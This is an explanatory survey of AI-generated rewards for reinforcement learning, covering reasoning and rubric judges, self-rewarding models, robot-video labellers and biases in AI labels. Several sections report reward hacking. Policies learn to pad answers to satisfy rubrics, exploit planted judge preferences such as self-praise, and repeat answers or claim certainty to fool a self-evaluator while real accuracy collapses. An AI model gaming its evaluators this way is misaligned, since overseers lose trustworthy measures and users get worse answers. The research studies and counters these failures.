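These weaknesses matter more as training gets longer. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. In the current training recipes it describes, a reward model or language model judge scores new answers over many rounds.

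### Judges that reason before they score

An ordinary reward model returns a number without explanation. A *generative reward model* writes an assessment, and a program reads the score from it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built one called DeepSeek-GRM from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each question, the model writes suitable principles, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

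The judge learns from ordinary preference data. It first learns to imitate assessments that gave the known best answer the highest score. The researchers left out questions that the original model always judged correctly, since these were too easy for it to learn from. For hard questions, they sometimes told the model which answer was best before it wrote its assessment, but it took shortcuts in some of these assessments. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the judge gets a reward of 1 if it scores the best answer above all the others and −1 if it doesn't, so it has to find useful principles by itself.

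The judge can produce different principles each time it runs, so adding up its scores from several runs gives a finer measure. Suppose one answer scores 8, 7, 8 and 9 in four runs, and another scores 8, 8, 7 and 7. The answers tie on the first run, but their totals are 32 and 30. A second model with a smaller output can also rate the assessments, so that only the better half count. The table shows how often each judge picked the best answer.

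| Judge | Average of four benchmarks | Questions with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 69.9% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, total of 32 runs | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 runs | 72.8% | 63.2% |

All of these models started from Gemma 2 and used compatible training data. A judge that wrote 32 assessments scored 4 points higher than an ordinary model that needs one pass, but the ordinary model was still better on questions with checkable answers. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better judgement. On a sample of 300 comparisons, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had only been through the imitation stage of training.

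The principles seem to help, since accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without them. But Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the judge only on fixed benchmarks and left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. Those benchmarks can't show whether a policy would learn to write answers that cause the judge to make mistakes.

### Judges that apply a rubric

A judge that chooses its own principles may apply different standards to similar answers. A *rubric* fixes the standards in advance as a list of criteria, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't.

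Mu and colleagues used one to control how a chatbot refuses. For their experiments they wrote a simplified safety policy and broke it into yes-or-no statements, for example that the answer includes a short apology or that it criticises the user's request. A language model reads each answer and gives a probability $\phi_i$ that statement $i$ is true. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i,$$

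where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. A program sets the weights $w_i$ using pairs of artificial answers whose correct order follows from the policy, such as a polite refusal and a preachy one. It looks for weights that put the better answer ahead by at least 1. There are only about 20 weights, so this takes a few minutes on a laptop.

The researchers refined the judge's prompts using 518 answers that people had labelled. The judge's accuracy on those answers ranged from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest. The researchers then compared three policies by hand.

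| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights needless refusals and unsafe answers equally. Someone more worried about unsafe answers might choose the policy trained on human labels. On a set of unsafe prompts from real users, a separate safety classifier passed 99% of that policy's answers and 95% of the rule-based policy's. Rules also suit refusals unusually well, and Mu and colleagues expect them to be harder to write for tasks such as essay writing.

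#### A rubric for every prompt

Gunjal and colleagues extended the idea to medicine and science by having a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt. It works from a reference answer and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

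$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had no special training. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their prompt.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained with the rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on the judge's plain 1–10 scores. A smaller experiment separates the effects of the rubric and the reference answer.

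| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and using both was better. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse than specific ones. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluations, so a policy that had learned to satisfy this particular judge would have scored well. The 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

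#### Meeting every criterion and failing the request

Suppose a user asks, "I left cooked rice out overnight. Can I reheat it, yes or no?" A short answer might be "No, bacteria may have grown in it, and reheating won't make it safe." A long answer might be a page about bacteria, storage and thorough reheating that never says no.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
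| Explains that bacteria can grow in rice at room temperature | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to store cooked rice | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to reheat rice thoroughly | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids suggesting that smell shows whether rice is safe | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 2.9/2.9 = 1 |

The long answer earns full marks, though a reader could conclude from it that the rice is fine if heated for long enough. Every judgement in the table is correct, so a more accurate judge wouldn't help. Adding "says no" as an essential criterion would only produce a tie, because both answers would then earn 2.9 out of 3.9. A page-long answer that said no somewhere would still beat the short one.

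Real rubrics have the same imbalance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% to criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something was absent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble.

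They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. When shown the rubric, these models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The evidence that the imbalance caused this is only correlational, and no people compared the answers. But the same models made both comparisons, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

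### How policies exploit judges

A weak judge adds its own errors to those of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judge's errors on criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
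| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical judgements were false credits. The share is much higher among new credits because training reinforces answers that the judge overrates. The rate rose by about as much with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The weak judge's reward rose throughout training, but the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

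The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or gave credit for a related but different point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

Judges also have preferences that no rubric mentions. To study how policies find them, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted preferences by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or praise for itself. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, and the exploitation began between steps 68 and 478.

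The policy tended to start exploiting a feature sooner if that feature was already more common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in failed answers, and the policy didn't begin exploiting it until step 478. This effect resembles alignment tampering, in which a habit is rewarded because it appears in the policy's better answers. Once the policy was exploiting self-praise on medical prompts, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

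The obvious remedy is a stronger judge, but it costs more and doesn't repair the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list but can't add criteria the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for and repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Where some questions have checkable answers, developers can also include rewards for getting those right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

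It also helps to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it tracked the stronger models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did. With the weak judges, the training reward did not show when that peak had passed.

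### Models that judge their own answers

If a policy improves while its judge stays the same, the judge may eventually be unable to distinguish between the policy's better answers. Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid this by using one model as both policy and judge, so that training could improve it in both roles.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A language model wrote the explanations and scores in the judging examples, and the researchers kept those that ranked answers as people had. In each round of self-judging, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores each answer out of 5 three times. The scoring prompt instructs it to give one point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a training pair for DPO.

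| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 times |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 times |

The model became a better judge without any new examples of judging. But GPT-4 decided which answers won, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so the growth in length may account for part of the improvement. However, the researchers' own blind comparison on 50 prompts matched GPT-4's ranking. Gains in mathematics and logical reasoning were small, which suggests the method mostly helps a model use what it already knows. Accuracy on some knowledge tests fell slightly.

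Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off, and a simple example shows why they might. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines a model's reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta=1$ and the current model as the reference, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share grows to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps if the first answer is right and hurts if it is wrong, and once the model always gives the same answer, further rounds can't improve it. A model that reads and marks its answers can do better, but only where its marks contain information that its first attempts didn't use.

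Some later methods try to improve the judging. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements and trains on the better ones. The method also explicitly limits length bias. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge mathematical reasoning one step at a time. Both methods still rely on the model's own standard, so an error in that standard can persist through every stage.

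#### Asking whether the answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reduced self-judging to a single question. After the policy writes a solution to a problem, an evaluator reads it along with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator replies "Yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.1 gives −2.30. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum of these log-probabilities.

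In one experiment, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base trained on grade-school math problems, with the current policy as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers. Such a fast rise probably means the model could already solve most of these problems and had to learn to do so reliably.

When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to raise its reward by claiming, without support, that logic allowed no other answer, or by repeating its final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that worked on most of them.

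Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when it had the answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor what the evaluator treats as correct. It isn't obvious why so few are enough, since a persuasive wrong answer would still get a high reward on the other 99%.

The question given to the evaluator also matters. In another experiment, the policy saw the correct answer to each problem during training and a random answer during testing. Policies trained to give correct answers learned to justify whatever answer they were shown. When the evaluator was instead asked whether the reasoning led logically from the problem to an answer, the policy largely ignored the random answer and solved over 80% of the problems.

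For tasks with no single correct answer, the evaluator can check whether a given text supports the answer. Adding this check to a reward for matching known answers raised accuracy from 62% to 70% on a test of faithfulness to unfamiliar or false texts. But average accuracy on the reading tests used for training fell from 62% to 57%, and accuracy on one that requires arithmetic halved.

Moonshot AI combined several of these ideas in Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. According to the company's technical report, the model compares its own answers in pairs using written rubrics, some of which are meant to prevent reward hacking. Training also keeps updating the judge on problems whose answers a program can check, so that its scores don't depend only on its own judgment.

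## Foundation models as labellers for robots and games

A language model comparing two written answers sees both in full, but a model judging a robot usually sees only camera footage, which can leave out what matters, such as whether a gripper is holding a handle or only touching it. The judge also has to follow motion, because a half-open drawer may be opening or closing. Early in training, the differences between clips are tiny. An untrained robot almost never opens the drawer, so a useful label may depend on noticing that its hand is 10 centimetres from the handle in one clip and 12 in the other.

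### Comparing captions in NetHack

Some games describe events in words, so a language model can judge them from text alone. NetHack, a dungeon game, prints short messages during play. In *Motif* (2023), the language model Llama 2 70B compares pairs of these messages without playing the game, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score messages. Llama preferred a message about a staircase and an orcish helm to "It's solid stone", since a staircase suggests progress. It had no preference between "It's solid stone" and an empty message.

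The learned score is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that guides exploration and that researchers can add to the game's own reward. Agents trained only on this bonus reached higher game scores than agents trained on the game score. But the method depends on the judge's knowledge of the game, and a smaller model, Flan-T5 XXL, wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

A robot's state doesn't come with a text description, so a programmer has to write code that turns it into sentences. Some states, such as the shape of a crumpled cloth, are hard to put into words.

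### Comparing images

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced the captions with camera images. Their method repeats the following cycle.

1. The policy acts, and the program stores an image of each step.
2. The program picks two stored images at random.
3. A VLM receives both images and a short description of the goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope". It describes each image and discusses whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
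4. A second prompt repeats this analysis and asks for a label, which can also be "no preference".
5. The program discards the pairs without a preference and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the rest. Each segment is a single image, so the model learns a score for every image.
6. As in PEBBLE, the program recalculates the rewards of all stored experience, and the policy trains on them.

Only the goal description changes from task to task. On the robot-arm tasks, the program requested 40 labels every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 labels in total. A person comparing a thousand pairs an hour would need 20 hours to supply that many.

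The seven tasks were all simulated: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Google's Gemini Pro supplied the labels for six of them. It did badly on cloth folding, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task.

The baselines for RL-VLM-F also get a reward from the same images and goal description. CLIP and BLIP-2 measure how well an image matches a text, and RoboCLIP does the same for video. Another baseline asks the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1. RL-VLM-F beat each baseline on every task where that baseline was tested, and CLIP and BLIP-2 solved only the pole task. RL-VLM-F also matched or beat training on labels from the benchmark's own reward on six tasks, but not on cloth folding. It did better than the benchmark's labels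 on the sweeping task, possibly because the benchmark also rewards grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole.

#### Why comparisons beat scores

The scoring baseline used as many VLM queries as the comparisons did, so the difference in results came from what the VLM was asked. The drawer task suggests why scoring did worse. The reward model trained on raw scores gave zero reward throughout a successful opening, probably because the VLM had scored most of its training images 0. A score of 0 is reasonable for a drawer that has moved only 2 centimetres if the question is whether the drawer is open. But if a 5-centimetre opening also scores 0, the robot gets no reward for pulling further, whereas a comparison can still rank the wider opening higher.

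The VLM gave more correct labels than incorrect ones on every task, as measured against the benchmark's reward. Accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images, so most errors came from pairs showing similar progress. The learned rewards were noisy and fluctuated during successful runs, but on two of the three tasks examined they were highest at the point of most progress. Asking for the analysis and label in one prompt, rather than in separate steps, reduced success on three of four tasks.

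The method assumes that success is visible in an image or a sequence of images, and the experiments used single images. A still image can't show whether a robot set a glass down gently or dropped it from a centimetre up. Wang, Sun and colleagues made the arm tasks easier to judge by moving the camera so that the object was near the centre, starting the gripper close to it and making the robot invisible in the images. On a physical robot, software would have to edit the arm out of each image. The policy received the exact positions of the objects from the simulator instead of working from images.

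### Labels or reward code

Reward code written by a language model takes almost no compute to run and people can read it, but it needs access to every quantity it uses, such as the distance between hand and handle. Wang, Sun and colleagues note that such methods usually assume access to the environment's source code and exact state. To reward cloth folding, a program would have to track many points on the cloth, and the relevant points change from one fold to the next. Comparing images avoids this tracking. Code is better when the important quantity is invisible, such as the contact force in the itch-scratching example, provided that a sensor measures it.

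RL-VLM-F's experiments didn't include reward code, because such code uses information that the other methods lack, but a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues did. According to the summary in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rewards learned from AI preferences worked best, though even these were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Code matched the task better than image-text similarity did, but only where the environment offered a useful symbolic description. Scores requested directly from a language model missed nuances in complex environments.

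### Repairing the labels

Later systems keep the comparisons and try to correct the judge's errors, train a better judge or give it more information.

PrefVLM (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025, *Preference VLM*) sends some of the doubtful pairs to people. Its judge, LIV, measures how well an image matches a text description. The program adds up these similarities over each 50-step clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. It then keeps the label if the current reward model gives LIV's choice a high enough probability, and reverses it if that probability is below 1 in 1,000. People label a sample of the pairs in between.

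The human labels train both the reward model and some small layers added to LIV. Those layers also learn to predict the robot's action from two consecutive images, a task that needs no human labels. When the researchers removed this task, success rose at first and then declined as the robot's behaviour moved away from the clips people had labelled.

On five simulated tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. After LIV had adapted to closing a window, 500 labels on top of those used for that task were enough for opening one. LIV's labels failed without human help, even with the filter. The filter relies on the reward model, so it can't catch errors the reward model has already learned. Ghosh and colleagues don't say who supplied the human labels, which often come from a program in experiments of this kind.

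#### A judge trained on robot videos

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a judge specifically for robot videos. They used Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, and kept five for testing. For each of the others, they made three sets of videos: complete attempts by a scripted controller, partial attempts in which the controller stopped halfway, and random actions. How each video was made determines the correct order, so nobody has to compare the videos.

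Other training pairs teach the judge to use the instruction. If the instruction is to open a drawer, the judge should prefer a video from that task to one from a door task, even if the drawer video shows random movement and the door video shows an expert. It should rate two door videos as equal. These pairs teach the judge to recognise the right scene, but that is much easier than recognising progress.

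On the five test tasks, the judge agreed with the benchmark's reward on 97.4% of pairs. These tasks were new but had close relatives in training. Closing a drawer was a test task, for example, while opening one was a training task. With 100 labels per task, three learning algorithms had these average success rates:

| Algorithm | Benchmark's labels | VLP's labels |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL, which learns a reward first | 62.9% | 71.0% |
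| IPL, which needs no separate reward model | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| CPL, which learns the policy directly | 78.0% | 83.8% |

VLP's labels did better than the benchmark's, which is surprising because the two sets were almost the same. On the button task they agreed 93% of the time, yet success under P-IQL was 73% with the benchmark's labels and 90% with VLP's. Liu, Bai and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's reward describes some tasks poorly. With only 100 labels, a few that differed by chance could also have a large effect.

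The judge's accuracy within a task was 97.0% whether the instruction named the object's correct colour or a wrong one. A judge that ignored colour would get the same result, and would be unreliable if a robot had to choose between a red cup and a blue one. Liu, Bai and colleagues nevertheless count the result as good generalisation.

#### Two judges and invented trajectories

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines two judges that tend to make different mistakes. A language model reads the robot's states and actions as lists of numbers. It can follow the timing of a movement, but may report events that didn't happen or misjudge where things are. A VLM can tell from selected frames where objects ended up, but often misses details of the motion.

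The program queries each judge several times with the clips in different orders and takes a majority vote. The judge's confidence is the average of its mean reported confidence in the winning votes and the share of votes that agreed. If four of five votes favour clip A with an average confidence of 0.9, the result is $(0.9+0.8)/2=0.85$. When the judges disagree, weighted rules favour the VLM if the clips look very different, and the language model if one movement is much jerkier than the other. If neither judge is confident, the rules favour giving no label. Sending the numbers and frames together to a single model worked poorly.

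PRIMT also uses a language model to create trajectories. Before training, the model writes programs that produce 200 attempts at the task. Many fail, but a clumsy reach for a button is easier to compare with a random movement than two random movements are with each other. During training, the language model edits a preferred trajectory at one important moment to make it slightly worse, for example by adding a hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. The reward model then learns to give the edited steps less reward and the unedited steps the same reward as before. This helps identify which moments led to the preference.

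PRIMT beat the other AI-labelled methods, including RL-VLM-F, across eight simulated tasks. It performed nearly as well as training on the benchmark's labels, and better on two tasks. In a preliminary test on a harder task, fitting a peg into a hole with two arms, PRIMT's final success rate was 64%, compared with 33% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for the benchmark's labels. But its language model needs the robot's numerical state, so PRIMT loses one advantage of judging from images.

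Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried the policies on a physical Kinova Jaco arm. PRIMT's policy lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10, compared with 4 and 2 for an earlier method that used only language models. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the policies transferred to a real arm but don't test whether the judges can label real video. With ten trials per task, the difference on lifting could easily be due to chance.

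The labels and trajectories cost about $120 per Meta-World task, compared with $84 for RL-VLM-F. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that people would charge $1,000–2,000 to label the same 20,000 pairs. That comparison overstates the cost of human labelling, because fewer labels are needed if they are accurate. The 2,000 labels that PEBBLE used in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments would cost $100–200 at the same rates.

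### Making wrong labels less harmful

The shaping method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* accepts that many labels will be wrong. It keeps a true reward, which is 1 for each step when the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. The model fitted to the VLM's preferences supplies only the potential for shaping:

$$\Phi(s)=0.9\,\sigma(r(s)),$$

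where $r(s)$ is the learned score of the image of state $s$. The potential stays below 0.9, so it can't outweigh the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Since shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, bad labels can only slow learning. RL-VLM-F offers no such protection, because the learned score is the entire reward.

This makes small judges practical. The researchers used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, for four Meta-World tasks and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, for three tasks in a simulated kitchen. They tested each judge on every ordered pair from 100 images. A judge that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

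| Task | Judge | Correct labels | Second image chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turning on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% |
| Flipping a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% |
| Pressing a button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% |
| Opening a window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% |
| Opening a door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Opening a drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% |

Ovis2 mostly chose by position. Shaping still sped up learning compared with the true reward alone, though only slightly on the door and drawer tasks. On the button task, the robot learned faster than with a detailed human-designed reward.

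When the researchers instead added the learned score directly to the true reward, the score helped on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. The burner labels were 70% correct, so fairly accurate labels can still hurt learning if a policy trains on them directly.

The researchers ran the door task with simulated labels of known accuracy to separate the effect of accuracy from that of the judge's other properties. Learning improved once 60% of the labels were correct. When every label was wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first but still learned the task.

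The protection depends on having a true signal of success. A simulator provides this signal automatically, but a physical robot needs a reliable success detector or a person watching. The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, so training may still take a long time to find that policy.

### General reward models and real robots

The evidence for RL-VLM-F, PrefVLM, VLP and the shaping method comes entirely from simulation, where the camera stays still and the scene resets itself. Two projects from 2026 trained general reward models on videos of real robots, then used those models to train real robots.

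In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested existing vision-language models (VLMs) on real-robot videos and found that none did well across all tasks. They then trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to rate a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Real-robot datasets contain mostly successes, so they used another VLM to create failures by pairing videos with instructions the robot hadn't followed. On short tasks, the trained models rated attempts better than much larger VLMs did. A physical robot learned better with rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it learned best with rewards from people.

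Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made more use of comparisons in *ROBOMETER*. Their data set has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts. They assumed that progress in a successful demonstration rises steadily from 0 to 1. This assumption doesn't work for failures, because a robot may, for example, pick up a marker, carry it to the pen holder and drop it.

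Comparisons let the model learn from failures without a progress score. The program creates three kinds of pair:

- a successful attempt and a worse attempt at the same task;
- a video that matches the instruction and one that shows a different task;
- a successful video and a version of it that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Robometer, built on a 4-billion-parameter VLM, learns to predict which of two videos is better, along with the progress and success shown in each frame of the first video. A program makes each pair in a way that determines the correct choice, so this method needs neither a human nor an AI labeller. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. During robot training, Robometer needs only one video, and its predicted progress is used as the reward.

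Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, including some from three kinds of robot or hand that were not in the training data. They used *Kendall's τ* to measure how well it ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. This measure is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

| Training | Ordering of attempts (τ) | Correlation with time in successful videos |
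|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The ordering improves greatly, but the last column hardly changes. Progress and time rise together in a successful video, so a model can do well on that measure without recognising failure. Robots in training fail often, so the ordering matters more. The RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on ordering. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%.

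In tests on a physical arm, training with Robometer's reward raised an existing policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while training with RoboReward reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward ended at 20%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Robometer's output determined when each attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Each result comes from 20 trials, and Robometer's own developers ran the comparison, but these tests are much stronger evidence for use on real robots than any of the simulated results.

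It is less clear how well such models work without further training. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) argues that general reward models need a lot of compute to fine-tune for each task, giving the example of about 8 hours on one graphics processor, and that ordinary VLM scores aren't smooth or calibrated from one moment to the next. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary, since Robometer got its results on the physical arm without it. But on a separate collection of robot failures, fine-tuning raised Robometer's τ from 0.44 to about 0.8. The same fine-tuning left the original VLM at 0.10 or below, so most of the benefit depended on Robometer's earlier training with comparisons.

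Robometer still judges only from images. Liang and colleagues warn that it can't detect excessive force or a weak grip until the effects become visible, and that it may miss rare kinds of failure. Because it looks at a sample of frames, it can also lose track of an important event earlier in a long task.

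## How accurate AI labels are and how human labels correct them

A simulated robot task comes with a reward that shows which of two clips is better, so researchers can count a judge's mistakes. Most chatbot requests have no such reward, so researchers can only compare an AI label with other labels. Those labels usually come from people, and the result depends heavily on which people gave them.

### What an agreement rate measures

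Suppose one of two answers is better, and an AI labeller and a human rater each pick it 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of pairs. The same AI labeller would agree more often with a more accurate human rater.

| Reference | How often the reference is right | Agreement, labeller right 80% of the time | Agreement, perfect labeller |
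|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Majority of three such raters | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| One expert | 95% | 77% | 95% |
| A checkable fact | 100% | 80% | 100% |

An AI labeller that agreed with a single human rater on every pair would also repeat that rater's mistakes. A high agreement rate can therefore mean that the labeller is accurate or that it shares human faults, such as a preference for flattery.

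On Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that people agree with each other 73–77% of the time. Lee and colleagues' best AI labeller agreed with the human rater 78% of the time, though on pairs where the rater had felt confident. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for chatbot answers. Two language-processing researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers, choosing a winner or a tie, without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 66.5% of the pairs; chance agreement would have been about 35%. On the pairs where they agreed, a panel of four open models matched their label 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label. Pairs on which two people agree are presumably easier, so the panel fell well short of human performance. It used compressed versions of models from 2024.

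People and an AI judge can have the same agreement rate but make very different errors. Suppose people's mistakes are scattered at random over the pairs, while the judge errs whenever the worse answer is longer, which is true of 20% of pairs, and never otherwise. Both are right 80% of the time, and both agree with another independent rater 68% of the time. But a majority of fifteen people would be right on over 99% of pairs, whereas a majority of fifteen runs of the judge would still be right on 80%.

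Training a reward model averages out some random label errors, because it fits one function to many labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the gaps between fitted scores shrink but the order stays mostly the same. But the model learns to reward length if that fifth all favour the longer answer, and the policy then learns to write long-winded answers. Even random errors may not average out for unusual kinds of pairs, which may have only a few labels.

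### Order and familiarity

Awuni and colleagues designed their study to separate several biases. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers.

The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% with Gemma as judge. Random variation in the verdicts can't explain rates this high, because if a judge with no order preference picks answer A with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. When the researchers averaged over both orders, as Lee and colleagues had, more than half the pairs became ties.

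Measuring whether judges favour their own model family is harder, because a Qwen judge may pick Qwen's answers more often than other families' answers simply because Qwen's are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. In this table, support is the share of comparisons that a family won, with ties counting as half.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference | Result of the obvious method |
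|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

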